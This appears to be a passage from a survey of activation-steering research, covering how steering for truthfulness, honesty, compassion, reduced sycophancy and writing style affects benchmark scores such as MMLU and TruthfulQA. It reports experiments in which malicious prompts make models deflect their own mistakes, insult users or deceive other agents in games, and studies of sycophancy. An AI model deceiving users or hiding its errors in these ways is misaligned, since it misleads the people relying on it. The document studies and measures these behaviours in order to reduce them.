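The early work on truthfulness edited attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in early 2023, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained a small classifier on the output of each head to tell true answers from false ones, using TruthfulQA questions. They ranked the heads by how well these classifiers did on answers they had not seen and steered only the best 48. If z is the output of a chosen head, the edited output is

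z′ = z + ασθ

Here θ is a direction of length one pointing from false answers towards true ones, σ is how much the head's output normally varies along that direction, and α was 15. Multiplying by σ gives a larger push to heads whose outputs vary more.

Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, improved from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA. This score combines truthfulness and informativeness. In a summary of the paper, Li defines an answer as truthful if it says nothing false and informative if it answers the question, so "No comment" is always truthful but not informative.

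As Li and colleagues raised the steering strength α, the model's answers kept getting more truthful but became less informative, so the combined score, usually the product of the two rates, rose and then fell. In an invented example, an unsteered model is truthful 40% of the time and informative 95% of the time, for a score of 38%. Moderate steering changes the rates to 65% and 90%, which raises the score to 58.5%. Strong steering changes them to 95% and 30%, which lowers it to 28.5%.

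Later studies found the same trade-off. In *Steering When Necessary* (2025), Llama 2 7B Chat's answers became less informative as the researchers steered more attention heads or increased the steering strength, and the best setting for multiple-choice TruthfulQA was not the best one for open-ended answers. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026), ActAdd, a simple method that adds a fixed vector, raised the combined score by 13% but made the answers noticeably less informative. Two methods that adjust the steering as the activations change avoided this loss.

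Li and colleagues also tested for losses outside TruthfulQA and found none. With steering, LLaMA-7B's MMLU score rose from 35.71% to 40.16%, and its scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, also rose. The MMLU result is weak evidence that truthfulness steering does not reduce knowledge, because the unsteered model scored only about 11 points above guessing and its score had little room to fall.

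### TruthfulQA gains and knowledge

Steering probably raises TruthfulQA scores without adding knowledge to the model. It leaves the weights unchanged, and in LLaMA-7B each head's output has 128 numbers, so an edit to 48 heads consists of 48 × 128 = 6,144 fixed numbers. These can hardly supply the answers to hundreds of questions about law, diet and history, but they can change which of the answers already available to the model is most likely.

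*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) notes that TruthfulQA questions test susceptibility to common misconceptions "rather than simple retrieval". Steering that makes a model more inclined to call a popular belief a myth would therefore raise its TruthfulQA score, because the questions were chosen to invite popular beliefs. It would not help with a chemistry question on MMLU, where the wrong options are mostly not myths.

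TruthfulQA scores can stay high, or even rise, while other abilities collapse. In Luo and colleagues' query-steering experiment, the setting with the best TruthfulQA score also had the worst average accuracy on HellaSwag and GSM8K. Phi-3 Mini kept most of its TruthfulQA score even when refusal steering cut its MMLU score to chance.

The gain may be smaller on newer models. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, reran inference-time intervention on Llama 2 7B Chat and had GPT-5.1 grade each answer from 0 to 1. Average truthfulness rose from 56.40% to 57.64% and informativeness from 25.56% to 27.84%, much smaller gains than the doubling on Alpaca. The model, judge and grading scale all differ, so it isn't clear which of them accounts for the gap. One plausible reason is that Meta had already trained Llama 2 7B Chat to avoid many of the falsehoods that steering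 corrected in Alpaca.

*Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) tested a newer method called FLORAIN and also found uneven gains. The combined score rose by 10.3 points on the original LLaMA-7B, 8.8 on Llama 2 13B Chat and only 3.9 on Llama 3 8B. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt as well brought LLaMA-7B from 31% to 45%, so prompting still improved on steering alone.

### Later studies that checked general ability

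Many truthfulness papers report only TruthfulQA, but some also run general tests. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B towards truthful answers. Its method, HiDRA, raised the combined TruthfulQA score whether it steered every token or only the prompt, and tinyBenchmarks scores stayed close to the unsteered models' scores. As in the refusal sweep, tests this short could miss a small loss. The TruthfulQA gain is also uncertain, since the researchers used 81 questions in total and needed some of them to build the vectors.

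A related aim, which Zhang and colleagues also pursued, is to make a model rely on a document it has been given. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) tested several methods for this. All of them made models better at using updated information in a passage, and all but SSV mostly caused small losses on MMLU and GSM8K. Without a passage, the models answered about as well as before. But when the passage was an irrelevant distractor, accuracy fell significantly for every method and model. MMLU doesn't test for this, because its questions come without misleading documents. A developer who plans to steer a model that reads search results would need to test it with bad search results.

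### Honesty and compassion in Llama 3.3 70B

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster et al., April 2026) is the most informative study of performance losses from steering. Herbster and colleagues used a malicious system prompt to make a model dishonest or cold, then tried to steer it back. Their main model was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which has 80 layers.

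In the honesty scenarios, the model plays a role in which it has already made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The honest and dishonest system prompts differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. A reply that leaves out the mistake counts as dishonest even if every sentence in it is true. The researchers built the vector from 50 scenarios and tested it on 112. For compassion, they used 50 emotionally difficult messages with warm and dismissive replies, and tested on 40 more.

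The steering direction came from a classifier that separates good replies from bad ones by their activations, averaged over each reply. On Llama, this direction was nearly the same as CAA's average difference, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.94 for honesty and 0.99 for compassion. The classifier's advantage is that it also supplies a threshold, m. If the component ρ of an activation x along the unit-length direction d is below m, the activation looks more like that of a dishonest reply than an honest one.

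The three methods use the same direction but push by different amounts:

- Steer-With-Fixed-Coefficient (SwFC) adds the same vector to every token, as ordinary activation steering does.
- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) leaves tokens at or above the threshold alone. It moves every token below it to one fixed target, s = μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest replies along d. The edit is x′ = x + (s − ρ)d.
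- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) also acts only below the threshold, but pushes each token in proportion to how far below it lies. The edit is x′ = x + 2α(m − ρ)d. With α = 1, a token ends up as far above the threshold as it started below.

The coefficients mean different things in each method, so α = 36 in StTP is not nine times as strong as α = 4 in StMP.

Herbster and colleagues chose the layer and coefficient that best restored each behaviour while keeping at least 90% of the normal model's coherence, as judged by another language model. They steered at layer 26 for honesty and layer 29 for compassion. The malicious prompt had reduced the behaviour score, which runs from 0 to 100, to 24 for honesty and 25 for compassion, compared with 93 and 81 under a good prompt. The unsteered model scored 82.2% on MMLU.

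| Steered towards | Method | Behaviour score | MMLU | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | SwFC | 75 | about 69 | about 13 |
| Honesty | StTP | 77 | 65.8 | 16.4 |
| Honesty | StMP | 62 | 78.9 | 3.3 |
| Compassion | SwFC | 78 | about 75 | about 7 |
| Compassion | StTP | 75 | 78.3 | 3.9 |
| Compassion | StMP | 71 | 82.1 | 0.1 |

Two other tests gave the same ranking. MT-Bench has 80 two-part conversations, which a language model grades from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval asks a judge to choose between the steered and unsteered models' replies, so a win rate below 50% means steering made replies worse. StMP stayed close to the unsteered model on both tests for both behaviours. StTP also stayed close under compassion steering but scored lower on both tests under honesty steering. SwFC scored below the unsteered model on both tests at the settings chosen for use. At higher coefficients, SwFC's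 MMLU score under compassion steering dropped below the 25% expected from guessing.

The coherence check missed most of this loss. Under StTP honesty steering, the model still wrote fluent replies and passed the check with a coherence score of 87, against 95 for the normal model, but its MMLU score fell by 16 points. This was also the strongest setting tested. The researchers chose coefficients based only on honesty and coherence, so a weaker one might have preserved more of the MMLU score with a smaller gain in honesty.

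### How harmless text gets steered

Scores on exam questions fell even though the method is meant to act only on dishonest tokens. Herbster and colleagues attribute the loss to where ordinary text falls relative to the threshold.

The classifier learned to separate honest confessions from evasive ones. Its training data contained no astronomy questions, so it won't necessarily classify such text as honest. On Llama, the activations of neutral tokens, such as those in AlpacaEval and MMLU prompts, often lie near or below the honesty threshold, so StTP and StMP both treat many of them as dishonest.

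The size of the shift depends on the method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0 and honest replies have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With α = 36, the StTP target is 2 + 36 × 0.5 = 20. StTP shifts a clearly dishonest token at −3 by 23, and StMP with α = 4 shifts it by 24. For a neutral token at −0.5, the shift is 20.5 with StTP but only 4 with StMP. Both methods leave a token at 0.1 unchanged.

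StTP thus shifts harmless tokens nearly as far as dishonest ones. Its rule is also discontinuous at the threshold. In the example, a token at −0.01 moves by about 20 and one at 0.01 doesn't move at all, so StTP could steer one word in an exam question and leave the next unchanged. Under StMP, the shift shrinks to zero as a token approaches the threshold, so misclassifying a borderline token has little effect.

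A target 36 standard deviations above the honest mean is less extreme than it sounds, because the researchers measured the standard deviation on averages over whole replies, which vary much less than single tokens do. It is still a large push for a word that needed no correction.

The results on a second model support this account. On Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model from Alibaba, StTP at the same α lost only about 0.6 MMLU points under honesty steering and 2.5 under compassion steering. Herbster and colleagues conclude that the loss on Llama came from the position of that model's threshold and not from StTP itself. Qwen's honest and dishonest replies were harder to separate than Llama's, so the benchmark score apparently depends on which side of the threshold neutral text falls on, not on how cleanly the two classes separate.

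StTP also restored less honesty on Qwen (from 31 to 66) than on Llama (from 24 to 77), so some of the smaller loss may reflect weaker steering. A more direct test would be to lower the threshold on Llama until exam questions are no longer steered, keep everything else the same, and rerun MMLU.

### The behaviour and the rule

On Llama, the three methods steered honesty with the same direction at the same layer, but their losses ranged from 3 to 16 points. Under StTP, steering honesty caused four times the loss that steering compassion did. The loss therefore depends on both the behaviour and the steering method. The behaviour and the model together determine where ordinary text lies along the steering direction, and the method determines how strongly it pushes that text.

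There is fairly strong evidence that, at least on Llama, the steering rule affects MMLU loss, and that StMP's smaller loss isn't simply due to a weaker effect on honesty. On the researchers' own scenarios, StMP raised honesty by 38 points, compared with 51 for SwFC and 53 for StTP. The gap was much smaller on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs. Llama's honesty score there rose from 53.6% without steering to 75.5% with StMP, 77.1% with SwFC and 81.2% with StTP. StMP and SwFC thus had nearly equal effects on MASK, but StMP lost 3 points on MMLU while SwFC lost 13.

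The results for a third behaviour, toxicity, are similar. Herbster and colleagues used a malicious prompt to make Llama insult people, then steered it back toward normal behaviour. SwFC raised the non-toxicity score to 85.0 and StTP raised it to 83.1, both close to the normal 89.2. On AlpacaEval, however, SwFC won only 6% of comparisons at the coefficient it needed, whereas StTP won between 44% and 51% at every coefficient tested. The researchers measured toxicity at layer 26 and AlpacaEval at layer 29, so the two sets of results aren't exactly comparable, but a three-layer difference is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

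Steering fewer tokens would also protect performance on exam questions, but it lowers honesty too much here. When the researchers steered only the generated tokens, not the prompt, StTP's honesty score was 42 instead of 77. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to reply. All the benchmark losses above come from steering every token.

Uniform steering also caused damage that a multiple-choice test can't detect. In ten-turn conversations with a distressed user, the share of repeated four-token sequences within a single SwFC reply rose from about 4% to 18%. StMP replies did not become more repetitive by this measure.

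### Honesty gains and lost ability

A loss of ability can be mistaken for honesty when the test is a game. Herbster and colleagues had Llama play *Among Us*, in which two impostors lie to the rest of the crew. Steering only the impostors towards honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. They left SwFC out of this test because impostors who had become worse at the game would also lose more often. The same concern applies to StTP, since honesty steering with it had lowered this model's MMLU score by 16 points. The StMP result is the safer estimate of the effect of honesty alone, although StMP also steers less strongly.

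MASK is less exposed to this problem because it measures honesty separately from accuracy, but for the same reason it can't detect a loss of knowledge. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) reports that spreading a fixed total amount of steering over many layers gave better MASK results than both no steering and single-layer steering in six of seven open models. These MASK results don't show whether the steered models lost knowledge.

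*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the April study, reused the honesty vector for Qwen3.6-27B in another game. Four agents choose among four rooms, and only one agent knows which room is deadly. Without steering, Qwen deceived the others in 86% of 49 games, often by keeping quiet or sending someone to the deadly room. With StTP, the rate fell to 67%, 35%, 4% and 0% at α = 0, 12, 24 and 36. StTP has an effect even at α = 0 because it still moves tokens below the threshold to the honest average.

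Casey and colleagues found no sign that steering impaired the model's play. Every choice of room registered, no game action failed, and no message broke down into repetition. But in separate replays without a length limit on the model's private notes, repetition increased with α, and the 300-character limit in the main games probably hid it. The steered model got its best outcome, a food room to itself, in 27% of games at the highest strength, down from 80%. The researchers think this happened because the model shared what it knew, though they can't rule out lost ability. They did not run MMLU or a similar test in this study, but the earlier loss of 0.6 points on the same model with the same method suggests that the damage to its knowledge was small.

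## Sycophancy, hallucination and other persona traits

A persona trait is a tendency in a model's behaviour, such as flattering users, making things up or wishing people harm. Developers usually want to reduce these traits, and can do so by subtracting a trait's vector while the model runs or by using the vector during fine-tuning so that the model never acquires the trait. The evidence so far suggests that the second method preserves MMLU accuracy better, although nobody has tested it thoroughly. A model steered against sycophancy may also start contradicting users who are right, which MMLU does not measure.

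### Persona vectors

"Persona Vectors" (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, introduced vectors for traits including evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Their method automatically extracts a vector from a plain-language description of a trait (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reuses the method for sycophancy and hallucination. The model answers a set of questions under system prompts that either encourage or discourage the trait. Another language model judges each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers filter the answers. The difference between the average activations of the two groups gives one vector for each layer.

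Persona vectors are computed with the same arithmetic as CAA vectors, but from whole written answers instead of answer letters, so there is no reason to expect them to bias the model toward A or B.

### Steering during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can give a model unwanted traits. For example, training on medical answers with mistakes can make a model generally more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. One remedy is to subtract the trait's vector from its activations whenever the fine-tuned model runs. The other, preventative steering, adds the vector only during fine-tuning.

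Steering a model toward an unwanted trait during training can reduce how much of that trait it learns. Suppose the training data pull the model 5 units along the sycophancy direction. Without steering, the weights change until they produce all 5 units. If the vector supplies 4 units during training, the weights have to produce only 1, which is all that remains when the vector is removed. Real training is less exact, but the example also shows why too small a coefficient leaves some of the trait behind.

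The finished model is an ordinary fine-tuned model, and nothing edits its activations while it answers benchmark questions, so any benchmark loss must come from its trained weights. Run-time steering changes the activations on every question.

### The dispute over MMLU

Chen and colleagues announced that preventative steering caused little or no loss on MMLU. A reader publicly disputed this, citing one of their plots. At a coefficient of 1, the evil score fell from about 90% to 50%, but the MMLU score also fell, from about 58% to 50%. The reader noted that this MMLU score was close to that of a model with about 1 billion parameters.

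If those readings are right, the model lost about a quarter of its margin over guessing while keeping more than half of the evil trait. The reader did not specify whether the plot showed preventative or run-time steering, but was replying to the claim about preventative steering.

In reply to another reader, one of the researchers posted a preliminary result that suggests the opposite. The researcher fine-tuned a model on correct medical answers while adding the evil vector at a coefficient of 3, strong enough to prevent all the evil that training on mistaken medical answers would have caused. The steered model scored 72.3% on MMLU, compared with 72.4% for the original model and 68.8% for a model fine-tuned on the same data without steering. The medical mistake rate was 4% for both fine-tuned models and 12% for the original.

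This doesn't answer the objection, which concerned data that made the model evil, where the vector had a harmful influence to counteract. The new test used harmless data to check whether an unnecessary vector would do damage. The vector apparently did none, and it even seemed to prevent the 3.6-point loss from fine-tuning alone. The reason is unclear, and a single preliminary run is weak evidence that the benefit is real.

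Chen and Arditi (2025) tested harmless data more thoroughly in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on correct medical answers and on answers the model had written itself, while steering with vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination at a range of coefficients. They describe the effect on MMLU as negligible.

### Learning new facts without hallucinating

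The follow-up also compared the two kinds of steering on the same task. Chen and Arditi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, using 20 question-and-answer conversations for each fact. The model learned the facts but also became more likely to hallucinate. They suggest this happens because new facts and invented ones both lie outside what the model originally learned, so training it to state new facts can make it more likely to state invented ones.

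They then looked for the coefficient at which each kind of steering brought hallucination back to its original level, a score of about 20 out of 100. The table shows how many of the new facts the model could still recall when asked questions worded differently from the training examples.

| Model | New facts answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | 93% |
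| Fine-tuned, run-time steering at 2.0 | 37% |
| Fine-tuned, preventative steering at 1.25 | 79% |

At about the same level of hallucination, run-time steering lost 56 points and preventative steering lost 14. Chen and Arditi report that run-time steering also lowered MMLU scores substantially, while preventative steering preserved them at every coefficient they tested.

The 56-point loss is probably due in part to general damage, since MMLU fell as well. But a vector that makes a model less likely to state uncertain things should especially impair recall of newly learned facts, which MMLU doesn't test. A developer who fine-tunes a model on company documents and then steers it away from hallucination could lose much of what the model learned from fine-tuning, even if the MMLU loss looked acceptable.

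Chen and Arditi steered every layer at once, a much heavier intervention than the single-layer edits in most studies, so their run-time losses may overstate the losses from milder steering. Still, in the two-option MMLU test on Llama 2, subtracting the hallucination vector at a single layer caused the largest loss of any setting tested.

### An audit across three models

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) repeated preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each model on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination while adding that trait's vector at one layer. The steering coefficient ranged from 0 (fine-tuning without steering) to 3 in steps of 0.25. The table shows each model's range of MMLU scores across both traits.

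| Model | Lowest MMLU score | Highest MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.7% | 76.2% |

The score varied by at most 2.1 points within any one sweep. Llama's scores span 4.9 points because they combine two sweeps, one for each trait. Two overlapping sweeps could span at most 4.2 points, so all of Llama's scores for one trait were higher than its scores for the other, even at a coefficient of 0. The training data therefore account for part of the spread.

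These flat curves are encouraging for preventative steering, but the steering was less effective than in the follow-up experiments. At a coefficient of 3, the three models still had hallucination scores of 70% or more. One likely reason is that Tang and colleagues steered one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them. The audit did not cover evil, the trait in the public objection, and each score comes from a single training run.

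Tang and colleagues measured coherence, but not MMLU, for run-time steering. Coherence stayed above 89% at a coefficient of 3 in every case except Llama steered away from hallucination, where it fell to 40%. A model that incoherent would probably do badly on a benchmark with written answers.

### Sycophancy steering on TruthfulQA

Testing sycophancy vectors on TruthfulQA goes back to two posts from the summer of 2023. In the first, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, Panickssery (2023) built a vector for the base version of Llama 2 7B from 5,000 pairs of texts. In each pair, a fictional person gave an opinion, and the model agreed in one text and disagreed in the other. The questions were matters of opinion, such as whether private firms have too much influence on language research, so neither answer was factually wrong.

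Adding the sycophancy vector at layer 29 of 32 lowered the model's TruthfulQA score, and subtracting it raised the score. When asked what happens if a penny dropped from the Empire State Building hits you, the model answered "you would be killed" with the vector added and "you would be fine" with it subtracted. Panickssery concluded that agreeing with people's opinions and repeating their misconceptions partly share a direction in the model.

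One reader suggested another explanation. Many TruthfulQA questions have two obvious answers, the popular one and the literal truth, and almost any vector might push a model from one to the other. The reader proposed testing this by steering with unrelated vectors, such as one for big versus small, which the original experiment did not do.

The second post, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering* (2023), used the chat version of the model and 200 TruthfulQA questions. Claude 2 and GPT-4 each scored the answers from 0 to 100 against a reference answer. Both gave lower scores as the steering coefficient rose towards sycophancy, and Claude 2 was stricter overall.

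Panickssery also noticed that steering away from sycophancy sometimes caused factual errors because it made the model more disagreeable. For example, the steered model answered no when asked whether all positive numbers are positive. The unsteered model also answered incorrectly, so this is a poor example of damage from steering, but the concern was reasonable. A reader asked for MMLU scores, which the CAA paper reported a few months later.

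A model that has become more contrary will often answer TruthfulQA questions correctly by accident, so the benchmark is badly suited to finding this problem. A fair test also needs questions where the popular belief, or the user, is correct.

### When the user is right

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) gave the unsteered Llama 3 8B Instruct opposing user claims in separate conversations, for example that the Earth is flat and that it is round. Buchan prompted the model to act as a friend in a casual chat and to begin with yes or no. The test used 25 pairs of claims, including six on settled facts, and ran each claim 20 times.

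Testing both sides of a question also helps distinguish sycophancy from a stable preference. The model agreed 90% of the time when the user preferred books to films but usually disagreed when the user preferred films, so it apparently preferred books. It was sycophantic about cats and dogs, agreeing with whichever side the user took. Buchan counted a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time, and seven topics met this threshold.

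The steering vector was the average activation before disagreeing answers minus the average before agreeing ones, taken at layer 8. Buchan added it with a coefficient of 2. On the sycophantic topics, agreement started at 93.2% and fell by 89%. On correct facts with a similar starting agreement of 95.7%, it fell by 14%. Across all the settled facts it fell by 20%, and the affected claims included that the Earth is round and that vaccines do not cause autism.

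A test that used only false versions of settled facts would have missed this. The unsteered model almost never agreed with them, so steering had almost no agreement to remove and the vector looked precise.

Lower coefficients did not avoid the loss on facts. At a coefficient of 1, the model agreed with 33% of sycophantic claims and 78% of correct facts, compared with 9% and 72% at a coefficient of 2. Most of the loss on facts had therefore already happened at the lower setting, which a developer might have chosen as the safer option.

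The prompt also seems to matter, though the evidence conflicts. With a plain question and no instruction to act as a friend, agreement with correct facts fell from 100% to 70% at a coefficient of 1. Buchan reports a drop of only 3% with the friendly prompt at the same coefficient, which is hard to reconcile with the 78% from the other test. The larger loss is more worrying because the plain prompt is closer to how people normally ask factual questions. The plain prompt also left little sycophancy for steering to correct, since the unsteered model agreed with only 5% of the sycophantic claims.

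These results come from one heavily compressed model and only six settled facts. They also measure whether the model will affirm a fact, which is different from knowing it. A model that wrongly disagrees with a user about the shape of the Earth might still choose the right option on MMLU, where no user has stated a view.

### Separating flattery from agreement

The loss on correct facts may come from how Buchan built the vector, because a contrast between agreeing and disagreeing captures agreement in general, including agreement with true claims. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates sycophantic agreement, where the model repeats a false claim although it can produce the right answer, from genuine agreement with a true claim, and treats flattery of the user as a third behaviour.

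In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10 and about 0.07 by layer 25. Steering along the sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 points on average across layers, and changed the more affected of the other two behaviours by 1.0 point. In Llama 3.1 8B, the changes were 7.1 and 0.6 points.

It seems possible to steer sycophancy with little effect on justified agreement, given the right labels and a late enough layer. But the main experiments increased sycophancy, because Vennemeyer and colleagues had kept only simple questions that the model could already answer, and it almost never agreed with false claims about them. Developers want to reduce sycophancy, and a vector that increases it without affecting justified agreement may not reduce it as selectively.

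### Personas of doubt

Another approach avoids sycophancy data when building the vector. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) took vectors for the roles of Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate from a public library. Each vector is the difference between the model's activations when it plays the role and when it acts as its usual assistant. They compared these vectors with a CAA sycophancy vector on Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, but still used sycophancy questions to choose the coefficients.

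The test used 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion and the model picks one of two answers. The score is

log p(answer matching the user) − log p(other answer)

and the table shows how much steering changed it. Larger negative numbers mean less sycophancy.

| Vector | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −1.82 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −1.70 |
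| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −2.27 |
| Random vectors at the roles' coefficient | −0.15 | −0.76 |

On average, the three roles achieved 68% of CAA's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. The Qwen figure is less impressive than it looks because random vectors of the same length also reduced sycophancy, though their effects varied widely. At CAA's coefficient, their average effect was −1.10, more than half of CAA's.

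Kelkar and colleagues then tested whether steering had made Qwen contradict facts, using eight true claims and eight false ones. The unsteered model, the Skeptic and Judge vectors, and CAA each gave the correct fact in all 16 replies. Devil's Advocate gave it in 13, and the other three replies were too unclear to grade.

The Judge and Skeptic roles did not preserve accuracy better than CAA when an AI reviewer graded the replies, although the reviewer could see which vector had produced each one. An earlier keyword-based scoring program had suggested that they did, giving Judge 14 out of 16, Skeptic 13 and CAA 9. The program had missed correct answers, including one in which the CAA-steered model plainly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4.

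The regraded result does not contradict Buchan's. The reviewer checked whether the reply contained the correct fact and ignored whether the model had agreed with the user. A reply that opened with "I must respectfully disagree" and then confirmed the user's true claim would have been graded correct, but it would have failed Buchan's yes-or-no test, and most users would also count it as a failure. Eight true claims are also too few to rule out a 14% drop, which would be about one wrong reply. Kelkar and colleagues did not run MMLU, and they list general capability among the things they did not test.

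### Steering attention heads against pushback

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, tested a different situation, in which the user says that the model's answer to a TruthfulQA question seems wrong. They trained classifiers to detect when a model was about to abandon a correct answer, then steered a few attention heads of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B along the resulting directions and compared this with steering the residual stream.

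Their main measure was the share of correct first answers that the model dropped under pushback. But the user's doubt is justified whenever the first answer was wrong, and a model steered to stand firm might then stop correcting itself. Their published scores make it possible to work this out. If F is the share of correct first answers, s the share of those that the model abandons, and c the share of wrong first answers that it corrects, then

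accuracy after pushback = F(1 − s) + (1 − F)c

The last column of the table gives c, calculated from the other three. All figures are in per cent.

| Model and steering | First answer correct | Correct after pushback | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, none | 52.4 | 42.6 | 40.7 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 4B, residual stream | 51.8 | 46.9 | 41.2 | 34 |
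| Gemma 3 4B, attention heads | 54.8 | 53.6 | 34.4 | 39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, none | 51.8 | 37.2 | 51.7 | 25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, residual stream | 52.4 | 39.0 | 44.2 | 21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, attention heads | 51.2 | 49.3 | 25.0 | 22 |

With the heads steered, Gemma corrected more of its mistakes, and Llama corrected about as many as before while abandoning half as many correct answers. First-answer accuracy stayed within about 2.5 points of the unsteered score, so steering had little effect on questions without pushback. The test is milder than Buchan's because the user only expresses doubt and never offers the right answer.

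Some of Llama's improvement may have little to do with sycophancy, because random vectors in the same heads cut the share of abandoned answers from 51.7% to 42.7%. Genadi and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU and ARC questions, but they reported only how often the models abandoned correct answers, which does not measure benchmark loss.

The clearest loss in the study came from steering several MLP layers of Llama at once. First-answer accuracy stayed at 51.8% with one layer steered, but fell to 49.4% with two and 41.5% with four, and some replies became repetitive or incoherent. A system prompt telling the model to stay truthful raised first-answer accuracy to 62.8% on Gemma and 58.5% on Llama, higher than any steering method. Under pushback, though, both models were less accurate with the prompt than with steered attention heads, and Gemma abandoned as many correct answers as it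 had without the prompt.

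## Sentiment, emotion and writing style

Developers often want a model to sound cheerful, formal or brief. The correct answer to a chemistry question is the same in any of these styles, so steering for style should reduce benchmark scores only slightly, and several studies found small losses. But a study of one commercial steering tool found average MMLU losses of 12 to 18 points, and a loss of almost 50 points for one style. Differences in steering method and strength probably explain most of the disagreement between studies.

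### Fourteen styles on the same exam questions

Goodfire's Auto Steer turns a request into SAE edits by generating examples that do and do not show the requested style, finding the features that best distinguish them, and choosing a target strength for each feature. Sprejer and colleagues gave it 14 requests. Ten were for harmless styles, such as funny, concise, technical or diplomatic. The other four, which they considered relevant to safety, were for persuasive, emotional, authoritative and misleading styles.

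Two models answered the same 171 MMLU questions for every style request, with instructions to reason in writing first. The control condition used the question alone. The second added the style request to the prompt, the third applied Auto Steer to the plain question, and the fourth did both. This produced 9,576 replies per model. GPT-4o-mini graded each reply from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it matched the requested style.

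| Model and condition | MMLU accuracy | Loss against control | Style score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, control | 64.1% | – | 2.78 | 4.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 66.2% | −2.1 | 2.98 | 4.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, steered | 46.3% | 17.8 | 3.34 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 52.9% | 11.2 | 3.86 | 2.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, control | 85.5% | – | 3.09 | 4.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 86.9% | −1.4 | 3.11 | 4.94 |
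| Llama 3.3 70B, steered | 73.4% | 12.1 | 3.57 | 3.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, both | 79.0% | 6.5 | 3.33 | 4.41 |

The 8B model's loss is large even when measured against the control instead of the prompted model, and its coherence score means many replies were hard to follow.

Losses vary widely between requests, which the averages don't show. The table lists the three smallest and three largest losses that the paper highlights for the 8B model.

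| Request | MMLU accuracy, steered | Loss against the average control |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | 61.4% | 2.7 |
| Concise | 60.8% | 3.3 |
| Diplomatic | 60.8% | 3.3 |
| Emotional | 33.3% | 30.8 |
| Humorous | 32.2% | 31.9 |
| Educational | 24.7% | 39.4 |

By subtraction, the other eight requests averaged about 47%. With 171 questions, the standard error of each score is 3 to 4 points, so the three requests with the smallest drops may have caused no loss. The educational result is as low as guessing would give, although the scoring also counted replies without a marked answer as wrong.

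The 70B model lost less on average, but its accuracy still fell to 62.0% with the educational request and 36.3% with the motivational one. The motivational loss, about 49 points, is larger than any reported for the 8B model in the paper's text.

Sprejer and colleagues point out that the styles with the smallest benchmark losses often matched what the model was already doing. Exam answers are formal and analytical, so the control replies scored 4.9 for professional style and 4.0 or more for diplomatic style, but about 1 for humour, emotion and motivation. This may explain some of the spread in losses. A tool that moves a feature to a target strength makes only a small edit if the feature is already near it, so the styles with small losses might be those where the tool changed little.

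The educational request doesn't fit this explanation well, because it caused the largest loss on the 8B model even though a clear explanation is close to what the model was asked to write anyway. Auto Steer may have picked unsuitable features for it or set them too high. Comparing the size of the edit across requests would help settle this.

### Whether the style or the steering does the damage

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that the steering mechanism, rather than the styles themselves, causes most of the loss, mainly because prompting for the same styles did not lower accuracy.

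That comparison is weak because the prompts changed the style so little. On the 70B model, prompting raised the average style score by 0.02 points on a five-point scale. On the 8B model it raised the score by 0.20, compared with 0.56 for steering. The increases were small partly because several styles already scored near the top of the scale, and the average may hide larger changes for individual requests. Still, if a prompt barely makes the model funnier, its unchanged accuracy is little evidence about whether being funny reduces accuracy.

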